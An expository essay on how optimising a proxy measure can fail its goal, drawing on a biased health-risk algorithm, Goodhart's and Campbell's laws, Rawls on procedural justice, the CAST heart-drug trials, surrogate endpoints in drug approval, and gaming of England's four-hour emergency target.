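# Defining success, and whether an optimised process serves the goal it was built for

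## What a goal, a measure and a successful process are

Optimising a process means adjusting it until it scores better on some measure. A hospital reorganises its wards to shorten waiting times, and an engineer alters a program's settings until its predictions improve. People who do this want some result in the world and use a number to guide their changes. Sometimes the number improves while the result stays the same or gets worse. Economists, social scientists and computer scientists have each described how this happens. Philosophers have asked what would count as the right result in the first place, and whether anyone can define it without referring to the process that produces it.

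The *goal* of a process is the outcome it is meant to bring about, whether or not anyone can measure it. The *measure* is the quantity people record and use to judge or steer the process. A *proxy* is a measure used in place of a goal that is hard to observe or slow to appear. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly people select, train or reward options for scoring well on the measure. A firm that dismisses everyone with below-median sales applies far more of it than a firm that checks its sales figures once a year.

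### The health-risk algorithm

American health systems run programmes that give some patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments with their doctor. Places are expensive, so health systems rely on commercial software to decide who should be considered for one. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used of these tools at a large academic hospital. Vendors usually keep such systems secret, but the researchers could see the tool's input data, its scores, the quantity it predicted, and what later happened to the patients.

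The programme is meant for the patients who would benefit most. Benefit is the difference between how a patient fares in the programme and how the same patient would have fared outside it, and nobody observes both. Health systems therefore use need instead, assuming that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most. The manufacturer then used future spending as a proxy for need. Its software took a year of insurance claims (age, sex, diagnoses, prescriptions and past costs, but not race) and predicted each patient's total medical costs in the following year. This hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and prompted doctors to consider the programme for those above the 55th.

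The software predicted cost well enough that an auditor who compared predicted with actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong. The sample included 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, and the two groups had similar later costs at any given score. At the median score, annual costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059.

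Black patients, however, were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Their laboratory results were also worse for blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia. The scores did not reflect this difference in health because Black patients received less care. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year. Obermeyer and colleagues cite earlier research on possible reasons: transport, work and childcare keep poorer patients away from clinics even when they have insurance, and Black patients have reason to trust doctors less and may get different treatment from them. Whatever the mix of causes, a better cost model could not have helped, because accurate prediction of costs "necessarily means being racially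 biased on health", as Obermeyer and colleagues write.

The researchers ran a simulation to gauge the size of the problem. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients the software automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%. In practice, doctors had the final say on enrolment but corrected only a little of the disparity.

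The researchers also trained three new models on the hospital's data. The models differed only in whether they predicted total costs, avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up in the year. For the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest, the table shows how much of each quantity they accounted for and how many were Black.

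| Model trained to predict | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models look much alike by the usual standards of prediction, and a developer could have defended any of them, but they select quite different people.

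Predicting total costs served the insurer's goal imperfectly and the patients' goal badly. The programme exists partly to save money, and Obermeyer and colleagues grant that predicting costs is a reasonable choice for that purpose. An insurer who wanted a list of next year's most expensive patients got one, but places did not go to the sickest, as patients might have wanted. These programmes prevent crises that end in emergency rooms, but they *raise* spending on primary care and help at home. An insurer hoping for savings should therefore care about avoidable costs, and the total-cost model did somewhat worse on those than a model built to predict them (18.7% against 21.5%). It is also fair to judge the software by the patients' goal, because its stated purpose was to predict complex health needs.

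When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients in its own national data. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then changed only what the model predicted, from cost to an index that combined health and cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

The optimisation pressure came from training, which fitted the model to cost, and from a cut-off that favoured the top 3%, not from cheating. Patients did not inflate their bills to get a place, and so far as anyone knows, the manufacturer did not want to disadvantage anybody.

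### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known statement about measures going wrong comes from monetary policy. A central bank aims to influence prices and economic activity, which respond slowly to its decisions and are also affected by many other things. *Monetary Policy and the Economy* (Macfarlane and Stevens, 1989) describes what it calls the traditional framework, in which the bank uses its instruments to pursue an intermediate objective that bears some relation to the ultimate one. In the 1970s the favoured intermediate objective was the quantity of money. Economists had estimated equations that linked the money people held to their incomes and to interest rates. If those equations remained stable, a bank could guide the economy by controlling the quantity of money.

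By 1975 many of the equations had broken down, according to Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, whose account is reprinted in the blog post *goodharts law* (2018). The oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have explained some of that, but Goodhart noticed that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the aggregates that governments had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year he remarked that any regularity in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Britain did not begin publishing monetary targets until July 1976, when the government announced one for M3, roughly cash plus bank deposits, as Hotson (2010) recalls in *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* from his time as a junior economist at the Bank. Goodhart later told an interviewer, in a piece published as Radix UK's *Big data*, that he is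 better known for this "throwaway line in a speech" than for his serious articles.

Evasion was part of the trouble with monetary targets. If a government restricts one kind of deposit, banks can invent another that falls outside the definition. But Goodhart's law can hold without evasion, as an example from Steele (1999), *What is Goodhart's Law?*, shows. Couples buy wedding rings before they marry, and many have children afterwards, so ring sales in April might well predict births a year or so later. Suppose a government that wants fewer births restricts the sale of rings. Couples marry without rings, or have children without marrying, and the correlation disappears because, though real, it depended on customs that the policy disrupted. The economist Robert Lucas made a closely related argument, now called the Lucas critique, but he concluded more hopefully that a forecast can stay accurate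 after a change of policy if the model behind it already includes how rational people would respond.

The American social scientist Donald Campbell had reached a broader version first. He presented an earlier form of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976) in Hungary in May 1974, a year before Goodhart's remark. Under Campbell's law, the more people rely on any quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was school tests. Scores are informative while teachers teach in the ordinary way, but once scores become the aim of teaching, they stop being informative and the teaching gets worse as well. Goodhart's sentence covers only the damage to the indicator, a lost correlation that need not harm anybody.

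*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) distinguishes Campbell's observation that participants exploit a metric from Goodhart's that an inference fails when the rules change. Most people now know only a 1997 paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is easy to remember, but it omits Goodhart's "tend to" and his restriction to statistical regularities.

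### Four ways a proxy fails

"Goodhart's law" has come to cover several mechanisms that have little in common. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sorted them with a simple model. A regulator, meaning anyone who controls a system, cares about a goal G but can see only a measure M. The system can be in various states s. The regulator picks a threshold c and accepts only states for which M(s) ≥ c. Raising c is optimisation pressure in its plainest form. A Goodhart effect occurs when such pressure makes the statistical relationship between M and G collapse, and that can come about in four ways:

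1. *Selection on noise* ("regressional"). The measure is the goal plus some error, so choosing the highest scores also means choosing large errors. Height helps in basketball, but the tallest player is rarely the best.
2. *Extreme values* ("extremal"). The relationship held in the range where people observed it, and pressure pushes the system out of that range. A wind gauge that works in a breeze may read too low in a storm beyond its design limits.
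3. *Mistaken cause* ("causal"). The regulator intervenes, and the intervention itself cuts the link between measure and goal. Restricting the sale of wedding rings would be a case.
4. *Adversaries* ("adversarial"). Other people have goals of their own and act on what they know of the measure. In colonial Hanoi the French government paid for rats by the tail, and residents began releasing tailless rats to breed, as the neuroscientist Oliver Braganza recounts in the University of Bonn's *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023).

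The Hanoi rat-catchers were *gaming* the measure: raising it on purpose by means that do not serve the goal.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that selection on noise is not Goodhart's law, and that the list omits several failures between a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out. The objection about noise has some merit. When a coach picks the tallest applicant, the relationship between height and skill in the population doesn't change. The coach just expects too much of that applicant. Manheim and Garrabrant include the case because only a perfect measure would avoid it.

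The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. If noise is the only problem, the best policy is still to choose the top scorer and expect a result somewhat below the score. If extreme values are the danger, it is wiser to stop short of the highest score. A suspected mistake about causes should be tested with an experiment. Adversaries are harder to deal with, and keeping the measure secret helps only until they discover it.

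The health-risk algorithm comes closest to selection on noise, except that its error is not random. Manheim and Garrabrant discuss measures that have another cause besides the goal. Medical spending is one such measure. It depends on illness and on access to care, so selecting for high spending selects for both. But the racial gap in health ran through the whole range of scores, including patients far from any cut-off. Spending had been a skewed proxy for need all along, so this is not strictly a case of Goodhart's law, which describes a proxy that is good until somebody optimises for it.

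### Targets that are the goal

In *goodhart as epistemologist*, the writer Dan Davies disputes the popular wording's implication that every target spoils its measure. Goodhart worked at a central bank, so he could hardly have opposed all targets. Davies reads him as objecting to intermediate targets, which people aim at because they seem related to what they want. Temperature remains a perfectly good measure of what a thermostat is for, even though the thermostat controls it as well as measuring it. Similarly, the number of infections remains a very good guide to whether a campaign to eradicate smallpox is succeeding, even when that number is the target. Central banks have mostly stopped targeting the money supply and now target inflation itself. Davies would even rename "teaching to the test", because he thinks the fault is in not testing for the outcomes one wants.

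The reply is right about the popular wording, and the health-risk algorithm supports his practical advice, since moving its prediction from cost towards health removed most of the bias without better statistics. But in his smallpox example, the goal is roughly the number of infections, while the ministry counts reports, and a district officer who expects punishment for every case has a reason not to report one. Similarly, a thermostat responds to the air around its sensor, so a lamp next to the sensor will leave the room cold. These measures are protected because they are very close to the goal and few people have both the motive and the means to separate them from it. Davies accepts that aiming at the right thing does not guarantee success, and he treats gaming as a wider problem than the one Goodhart had found. Braganza's view in the University of Bonn interview is compatible with this.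 He says that using a proxy creates pressure that pushes it away from the goal, but that this need not make the proxy useless, and other forces may hold it in place. For example, a firm whose internal targets lead it to make unusable products goes out of business.

### What success is

People can aim at what they care about only if they know what that is. Manheim observes that Goodhart and Campbell both assumed a coherent, understood goal. But people want schools to prepare students for work, make them curious, turn them into informed citizens and leave them satisfied with their lives. The results take decades to show, and the aims partly conflict. No measure can track all of them closely, and a compromise that hides the conflict may produce a target that serves nobody. Health presents some of the same difficulty. Obermeyer and colleagues say there is no single precise way to measure it,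 and their own count of chronic conditions is another proxy, though a far better one than cost.

The process itself may also determine what counts as success. The philosopher John Rawls drew the relevant distinctions in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), while asking what makes a procedure just. They depend on whether there is an *independent standard*, a test of the right result that one can state without mentioning the procedure. His examples appear in *Procedural justice* (2015), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*.

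Rawls calls a procedure *perfect* when there is an independent standard for the result and following the procedure guarantees that the result meets it. For example, two people want to share a cake fairly, and the standard is that each should get at least half. One cuts and the other chooses. The cutter makes the pieces equal because she knows the chooser will take whichever looks larger, so each gets at least half by her own estimate.

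A criminal trial too has an independent standard, that the court should convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. The verdict does not change whether the accused committed the crime. A trial is an *imperfect* procedure because no rules of evidence ensure that courts always reach the right verdict.

A fair gamble is a different kind of procedure, called a *pure* procedure. Say five friends start with £20 each and bet all evening, willingly, at even odds and without cheating. They might finish with £20 each, or one of them might leave with the whole £100. Neither result is correct in advance, and whichever occurs is fair because fair betting led to it. Rawls adds that the procedure makes its outcome fair "only when it is actually carried out" (quoted in Poama, 2012, *The Globalization of What?*), so none of the friends may take the £100 at the start of the evening on the grounds that she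 could have won it.

Rawls wanted to apply the idea to the principles of a society, not just to gambling. In his "original position", people choose these principles without knowing what place they will have in the society. The principles are just because people would agree to them in that fair situation. Constructivists in ethics take a similar view of moral principles more generally.

What can count as a mistake depends on the kind of procedure. A flawless trial can still convict an innocent person, and new evidence can reveal the error, but no new evidence can show that a fair gamble had the wrong result. Obermeyer and colleagues were able to find a fault in the software because illness is a fact independent of the risk score. If the hospital had defined need as whatever the software scored highly, it would have turned an imperfect procedure into a pure one, but the same Black patients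 would still have had untreated high blood pressure.

People disagree about where a given institution belongs. The legal theorist David Luban argued that international criminal tribunals draw their legitimacy from the visible fairness of their procedures and punishments, which makes them similar to the gamble. Poama answers that even these trials exist to punish the guilty rather than the innocent, and that people value the procedure for getting this right. He borrows an example from the philosopher Antony Duff, in which a man's neighbours hold a scrupulously fair hearing into whether he has committed adultery. The man can still tell them that it is none of their business, because the fairness of the hearing does not give them the right to hold it.

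In *On Rawls's Distinction between Perfect and Imperfect Procedural Justice* (2004), Martin Gustafsson raised a more technical objection: whether a procedure counts as perfect or imperfect depends on how it is described. The standard examples show how this could be so. Cutting and choosing guarantees a fair division if the description includes a cutter who makes the pieces equal in her own eyes, but with a blunt knife and an unsteady hand, she may be left with what she regards as the smaller piece. A trial would also be perfect if it were described as one in which the jury weighs all the facts correctly and votes accordingly. Cutting the cake seems perfect and the trial imperfect partly because the usual account idealises the people dividing the cake but not the people in court.

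Poama keeps the trial among the imperfect procedures because the rules courts actually use cannot always lead to a true verdict. That is correct about real trials, but it does not answer Gustafsson's point about the cake. The sensible response is to describe a process as people actually run it, with the knives and juries they have, before claiming that it guarantees anything. Gustafsson's point does not affect the distinction between the trial and the gamble, however. A different description of a jury's habits implies a different error rate, but there is still a fact about who committed the crime.

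That line comes first in judging any optimised process, since a measure can only be wrong about something. The nine cases ahead range from a drug trial to ethical method, and the same three questions apply to each:

1. Is there a standard of success independent of the process?
2. Does the measure track it?
3. Does the measure still track it once people or machines push on the measure?

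## Heart drugs that suppressed irregular beats and raised deaths

Doctors who treat people after a heart attack want them to survive. Survival is a clear, independent standard because anyone can count deaths without knowing how a drug works. But counting deaths in a trial is slow and expensive, and in the 1980s many doctors judged treatment by a quicker measure, the number of extra heartbeats on a portable recorder.

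### Why doctors treated the extra beats

A ventricular premature depolarisation is an extra heartbeat in which one of the lower chambers contracts before it has filled. Patients often feel nothing, but doctors worried because heart patients with these beats had almost four times the usual risk of dying from cardiac complications (Fleming and DeMets, 1996, *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*). The beats could plausibly cause such deaths, since an extra beat can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping. Between 8% and 15% of people who recovered from a heart attack died within the following year, about half of them suddenly. If extra beats caused the sudden deaths, a drug that suppressed the beats should prevent those deaths.

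Encainide and flecainide suppressed irregular beats very well. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved both drugs for life-threatening arrhythmias and for milder ones that caused symptoms, but doctors also gave them to people with benign extra beats. By April 1989, the manufacturers estimated, more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of them. The cardiologist James Maloney cites that figure in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1989) and adds that advertisements in medical journals had played down the drugs' known risk of causing dangerous rhythms.

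Earlier trials offered little support for the practice. Only beta-blockers had reduced deaths after a heart attack, and they have many effects besides steadying the heart's rhythm, according to the ClinicalTrials.Veeva registry entry *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. Trials of other drugs had found no significant benefit, but most were small and had not selected patients with frequent extra beats, so supporters could fairly argue that nobody had tested the idea properly.

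The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute started a pilot study in 1982. It was too small to detect an effect on deaths, but it showed how noisy the measure of suppression was. Pratt, Hallstrom and colleagues (1991), in *Avoiding interpretive pitfalls when assessing arrhythmia suppression after myocardial infarction*, looked at the 100 patients who had taken a placebo for a year. After one recording, 27% of them appeared to have had their extra beats suppressed, defined as a 70% reduction. After six recordings the figure was 48%, so a doctor who kept checking had a good chance of seeing a placebo appear to work.

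### The trial

The full Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, began enrolling patients in June 1987. They had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. The investigators first gave each patient a study drug openly and adjusted the treatment while monitoring recordings of the heartbeat. Patients entered the randomised stage only if a drug cut extra beats by at least 80% and runs of rapid beats by at least 90%, according to the institute's summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. Of the 2,309 patients recruited by 30 March 1989, 1,727 had qualified. The investigators randomly assigned each of them to the drug that had worked or to a matching placebo.

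This screening favoured the theory, because everyone who stayed on a drug had already responded to it and most patients who tolerated the drugs badly had dropped out. Wyse, Hallstrom and colleagues (1991), in *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial (CAST)*, found that those who dropped out were sicker, and that 8.5% of them died or needed resuscitation from cardiac arrest, against 4% of the patients randomised to placebo. The low death rate on placebo made it harder for the drugs to show a benefit, but it cannot explain why they did harm.

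On 11 April 1989 the trial's safety board reviewed the interim results and was surprised to find that 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989) gives these figures, which amount to death rates of 7.7% and 3.0% over an average of ten months. The investigators stopped both drugs that month, and the story reached the front page of the *New York Times* before most doctors had seen any data.

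Journal Watch reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. Those are death rates of 8.3% and 3.5%, or roughly one additional death for every 21 people treated. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

The third drug, moricizine, had shown no significant harm by then, so the investigators continued testing it under the name CAST-II. They now looked for patients at greater risk of serious arrhythmia and allowed a higher dose, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992). In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, against 3 of 660 who did not take it. The investigators stopped this trial early as well, in August 1991. Over the longer phase, there were 49 deaths or cardiac arrests from arrhythmia on moricizine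 and 42 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010). Starting moricizine was therefore dangerous, and nobody found a later benefit to offset this. The evidence that long-term use killed people is much weaker than for the other two drugs.

### Predicting death and causing it

Extra heartbeats can predict death without causing it. Suppose a heart attack leaves a scar that produces extra beats. If some of those beats turn into fibrillation, removing them saves lives. But if the scar produces fatal rhythms separately, patients with more extra beats will still die more often, because they have worse scars, and removing the beats won't heal the scar or reduce the danger.

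Neither arrangement explains why the drugs *raised* deaths. For that, the drugs need a harmful effect of their own. According to Fleming and DeMets, the most important reason markers are misleading is that a treatment may affect the outcome by a path that bypasses the marker. Maloney described one such path in 1989. A drug that reduces extra beats on an ordinary day might also make fibrillation easier to trigger when part of the heart next runs short of blood. A heart recorder would detect the reduction in extra beats but not the added risk of fibrillation.

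The death counts alone cannot rule out that suppressing extra beats is itself harmful. Akiyama, Pawitan and colleagues (1991), in *Increased risk of death and cardiac arrest from encainide and flecainide*, provide some evidence against it. They divided patients by whether their electrocardiogram showed Q waves, a lasting trace of some heart attacks. The study drugs had suppressed extra beats about equally well in both groups, but encainide and flecainide raised the rate of death and cardiac arrest from 1.0% to 8.7% in patients without Q waves and from 4.6% to 7.8% in patients with them. If suppression itself were the cause, the increases should have been similar. The group without Q waves was small, so the exact ratio is unreliable. But the drugs also increased cardiac deaths that did not come from arrhythmia, from 5 to 17, which again suggests an effect on the heart that the recordings missed.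 The investigators could not identify the mechanism in 1991. A more recent review, *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, attributes the deaths to scarring and to remaining shortages of blood supply.

In these trials, patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress went on to have about 40% fewer arrhythmic deaths and cardiac arrests than patients whose beats were hard to suppress. Most of that gap remained after the investigators adjusted for differences in heart function and medical history. A cardiologist who saw this correlation without a placebo group would have credited the drug for the responders' better survival. But patients responded because their hearts were healthier, and continuing to take the drug raised their risk of death.

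A drug can improve a marker and still raise deaths, even if the marker does cause deaths and the drug has no other effect. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 90 have extra beats that are harmless to them, and 10 have none but would die if they developed them. A drug stops the beats in the 90 and starts them in the 10. The number of people with extra beats falls from 90 to 10, and deaths rise from none to 10. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that random assignment does not prevent this, because a trial randomises the drug and not the marker.

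Doctors chose drugs for their power to suppress extra beats, and that criterion did not exclude drugs that harmed the heart in other ways. Nobody had to game the recordings for this to happen. In Manheim and Garrabrant's classification, this is mostly a mistake about causes.

Philosophers of medicine disagree about the lesson. Howick uses the case to argue that statistical evidence should outrank reasoning about mechanisms, while Holman replies that the drug industry's influence distorted the evidence and the case cannot settle that question. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* sets out both readings. Holman has a point, because the known mechanisms suggested both benefit and harm, and the advertising stressed the benefit. But even with an honest account of both, doctors would have needed to count deaths to learn which effect was larger.

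### Prentice's conditions

A *surrogate endpoint* is a laboratory measurement or physical sign that researchers use in a trial in place of how patients feel, function or survive. In 1989, the year CAST's first two drugs failed, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a definition of a valid one. A test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome, as *Informed decision‐making* recounts. Call the treatment Z, the surrogate S and the true outcome T. Researchers usually check four conditions, which *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* lists in this working form:

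1. The treatment improves the true outcome T.
2. The treatment improves the surrogate S.
3. S and T are correlated.
4. Once S is taken into account, the treatment makes no further difference to T. In symbols, P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

The last condition does most of the work. It requires the surrogate to capture the treatment's whole effect, including its side effects.

CAST admitted only patients whose extra heartbeats the drugs had suppressed, so the drugs did improve the surrogate measure, but they did not improve survival. The correlation between extra beats and death was less certain than doctors had assumed. Earlier studies had found it, but in CAST's placebo group death rates did not rise with the frequency of extra beats, perhaps because screening had left a fairly uniform set of patients.

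A simple calculation shows how badly the fourth condition failed. Suppose patients with frequent extra beats have a 4% risk of death and patients without them have a 1% risk. If the surrogate captures the drug's whole effect on death, those risks are the same on the drug and off it. A drug that clears the beats in 80% of patients then gives an overall risk of 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 4% = 1.6%, while a drug that clears them in no patients leaves it at 4%. No mixture of the two risks can exceed 4%, so if the death rate more than doubles, the drug must be affecting survival in a way the surrogate doesn't capture.

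Applying the conditions this way requires the death counts, but surrogates are used to avoid waiting for those counts. Fleming and DeMets note that correlation is usually easy to verify, unlike full capture. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* explains that a single trial also tends to have too few patients to check full capture. The reporting guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

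### Comparing effects across trials

Correlation among patients can mislead even inside a randomised trial. *Presentation by Thomas Fleming*, a talk published by the National Academies, describes a study of Epogen, a drug that raises the share of red cells in the blood of people with kidney failure. Within both the standard-dose and high-dose groups, every 10-point rise in that share was associated with a 30% lower risk of death. The high dose raised the share by nearly 10 points more than the standard dose, so one would have expected deaths to fall by at least 25%, but they rose by 30%. Patients with more red cells may have been healthier in other ways, and the extra drug probably caused blood clots.

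Trial-level validation instead compares treatment effects across many randomised trials. For each trial, researchers calculate how much the treatment changed the surrogate and how much it changed the true outcome. If the two effects rise and fall together, the effect on the surrogate in a new trial gives some basis for predicting the effect on the outcome. Patients' prior health cannot easily create this pattern, because random assignment balances it between the groups in each trial. Fleming's example was 18 trials of chemotherapy after colon cancer surgery, in which treatments that did more to delay or reduce recurrence extended survival in proportion.

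This is much better evidence than a correlation among patients, but it requires years of trials that measure the true outcome. It also covers only the kinds of treatment in those trials, because a new drug can affect patients in ways the marker doesn't capture. Statins lowered LDL cholesterol and reduced deaths. Torcetrapib, given with a statin, improved both LDL and HDL cholesterol, but investigators stopped its trial early because more patients died.

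### What surrogates are good for

Surrogates make trials smaller, shorter and cheaper. According to Fleming and DeMets, a trial of whether finasteride prevents prostate cancer might have needed more than 50,000 men to detect an effect on symptomatic disease or deaths, and using biopsy results instead cut that number by a factor of three. Waiting for certainty can also do harm when people have a fatal illness, and counts of drug harms leave out those who die before a good drug arrives.

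Some surrogates have proved reliable. Blood pressure predicts the benefit of several classes of drugs for hypertension. Cholesterol had a poor record at first. Across 50 early trials, treatment lowered it by 10% on average, but total deaths rose by 1% because more deaths from other causes offset the fall in deaths from coronary disease. Then, in a Scandinavian trial, simvastatin cut cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%. The FDA now accepts lower LDL cholesterol as evidence for ordinary approval.

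Surrogates can also make a good drug look useless. Children with chronic granulomatous disease get serious infections because their immune cells kill bacteria poorly. Researchers nearly used bacterial killing as the endpoint for a trial of gamma-interferon, but they counted infections instead. The drug reduced infections by 70% but had no effect on bacterial killing.

### Accelerated approval

For ordinary approval, the FDA accepts surrogates with a body of evidence that they predict clinical benefit. Since 1992 it has also granted *accelerated approval* to drugs for serious conditions based on a surrogate that is only ["reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit"], and the manufacturer must then run a trial to confirm the benefit. The pathway grew out of the HIV crisis, and it gave patients early access to HIV drugs and to imatinib for a form of leukaemia. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond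 (2026) report in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* that Merck estimates the pathway made its cancer drug Keytruda available about three years sooner.

For years the follow-up was slow. In 2022 federal inspectors found that 35 of 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials had missed their original completion dates. That year Congress passed a law letting the FDA require confirmatory trials to be under way at approval and withdraw failed drugs faster. By 2025 the agency had issued guidance on both powers and on when a surrogate is good enough. The FDA withdrew six approvals for cancer uses between 1999 and 2021 and has withdrawn 25 since.

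Most of the evidence on whether these drugs help people live longer or better comes from cancer drugs, because they received more than 80% of accelerated approvals between 2010 and 2020. In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, 34 of 102 confirmatory trials showed a significant effect on survival. Only 35 trials reported on quality of life, and 14 of those showed a significant effect.

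In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) studied 90 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2012 to 2020. They estimated that about 179,000 people on Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, had early access to the drugs for these uses. Of these patients, about 45% received a drug for a use with a demonstrated survival benefit, and 17% for a use that later lost its approval. Early access added an estimated 76,000 years of life, but three of the 90 approvals accounted for 68% of the gain.

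A cancer drug may work even if its trial shows no survival benefit, because trials often let patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug when their cancer progresses, which can hide a real difference. Full approval does not prove that a drug helps patients live longer or better. In more than half of accelerated approvals, according to Naci and colleagues, the confirmatory trial also relied on a surrogate. Common cancer surrogates, such as tumour response and the time before a cancer grows, are only weakly to moderately associated with survival or quality of life.

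Pressure to approve can also weaken the standard for the surrogate. The FDA's advisers voted against ordinary approval for the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm because the evidence of clinical benefit was inadequate. In 2021 the agency instead gave it accelerated approval based on a surrogate, its effect on amyloid plaques in the brain. With Exondys 51, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, key FDA staff thought patients would need at least 10% of the normal level of the protein dystrophin before a benefit was reasonably likely. The agency approved the drug in 2016 on levels below 1%. Its manufacturer, Sarepta, published confirmatory results for two of its drugs of the same type in November 2025. After 96 weeks, patients who took them were not significantly better at climbing stairs than patients on placebo. Sarepta still plans to seek full approval.

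## The four-hour target in English emergency departments

Doctors drew the wrong conclusion from the heart recordings in CAST, even though nobody had tampered with them. Waiting times in an emergency department are easier to manipulate, because managers use them to judge the same staff who decide when each patient leaves.

In 2000 the British government pledged to shorten waits throughout the National Health Service (NHS). For emergency departments (A&E), this became a limit of four hours from a patient's arrival to their admission, transfer or discharge. The government set the target at 98% of patients from December 2004 and lowered it to 95% in November 2010. Shorter waits were a goal in themselves, since some people had been spending 12 hours on trolleys. They were also a proxy for better care, because delay can kill someone with a stroke or sepsis.

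Hospitals had strong reasons to comply. From 2001 to 2005, each NHS trust, the body that runs one or more hospitals, received a public rating of zero to three stars. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls this practice "naming and shaming". Managers of trusts that kept missing the target were likely to lose their jobs. Later, hospitals also faced fines. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the 95% target in a given week owed about $300 for each patient who had stayed more than four hours, more than twice the average payment for treating a patient, according to *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019). Hospitals bought software that tracked how long each patient had been there, and some screens showed a patient's name in red after three hours.

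The official figures improved quickly. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in A&E. Between April and June 2004 only 5.3% did, although more people were attending.

### What the records of gaming can show

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) collected the early evidence that some of this improvement was not real. One study it cites found that departures peaked at the four-hour mark. Later data used by Gruber and colleagues show a very large peak there, while a large Californian hospital with no such target has no comparable peak. The target clearly changed something, but the peak would look the same whether staff made real decisions faster, moved patients to a ward to stop the clock, or recorded an earlier departure time.

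The last digits of the recorded times give some evidence of whether entries were falsified. Honest times should end in each digit from 0 to 9 about equally often, but invented ones often do not. Gruber and colleagues used this test to estimate that hospitals had miscoded fewer than 1% of records. A careful forger could pass it, but the researchers also point out that 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011–12. Hospitals willing to falsify times would presumably have closed such a small gap to avoid the fines. This evidence is fairly good for 2011 to 2013 but weaker for the years when the star ratings were new.

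In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96% of patients had left within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a national survey said they had. Patients gain nothing by exaggerating their waits, but they do misjudge time, and some may have counted the wait until they reached a ward bed. The survey cannot show which figure was wrong, but patients also reported an improvement, from 69% two years earlier.

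Surveys by the British Medical Association, the doctors' union, found that hospitals commonly drafted in extra staff and cancelled planned operations during the week when the government measured their performance. The extra staff helped patients who came that week, but the week's results are a poor guide to the rest of the year, and A&E statistics do not include the people whose operations were cancelled. The surveys show that hospitals did these things, but not how much of the national improvement resulted from them.

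Inspectors found hospitals that kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. An ambulance in a queue cannot answer another call, so the delay may harm someone who never reaches the hospital. Inspectors also found that one hospital had put trolleys in hallways and relabelled them as beds, which helped it meet a separate 12-hour limit on waits for admission. Inspectors can find practices that would not appear in a spreadsheet, but only at the hospitals they visit.

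The clearest evidence of altered times concerns the ambulance service, which had to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under the limit, which improved the recorded figures without getting help to patients any sooner.

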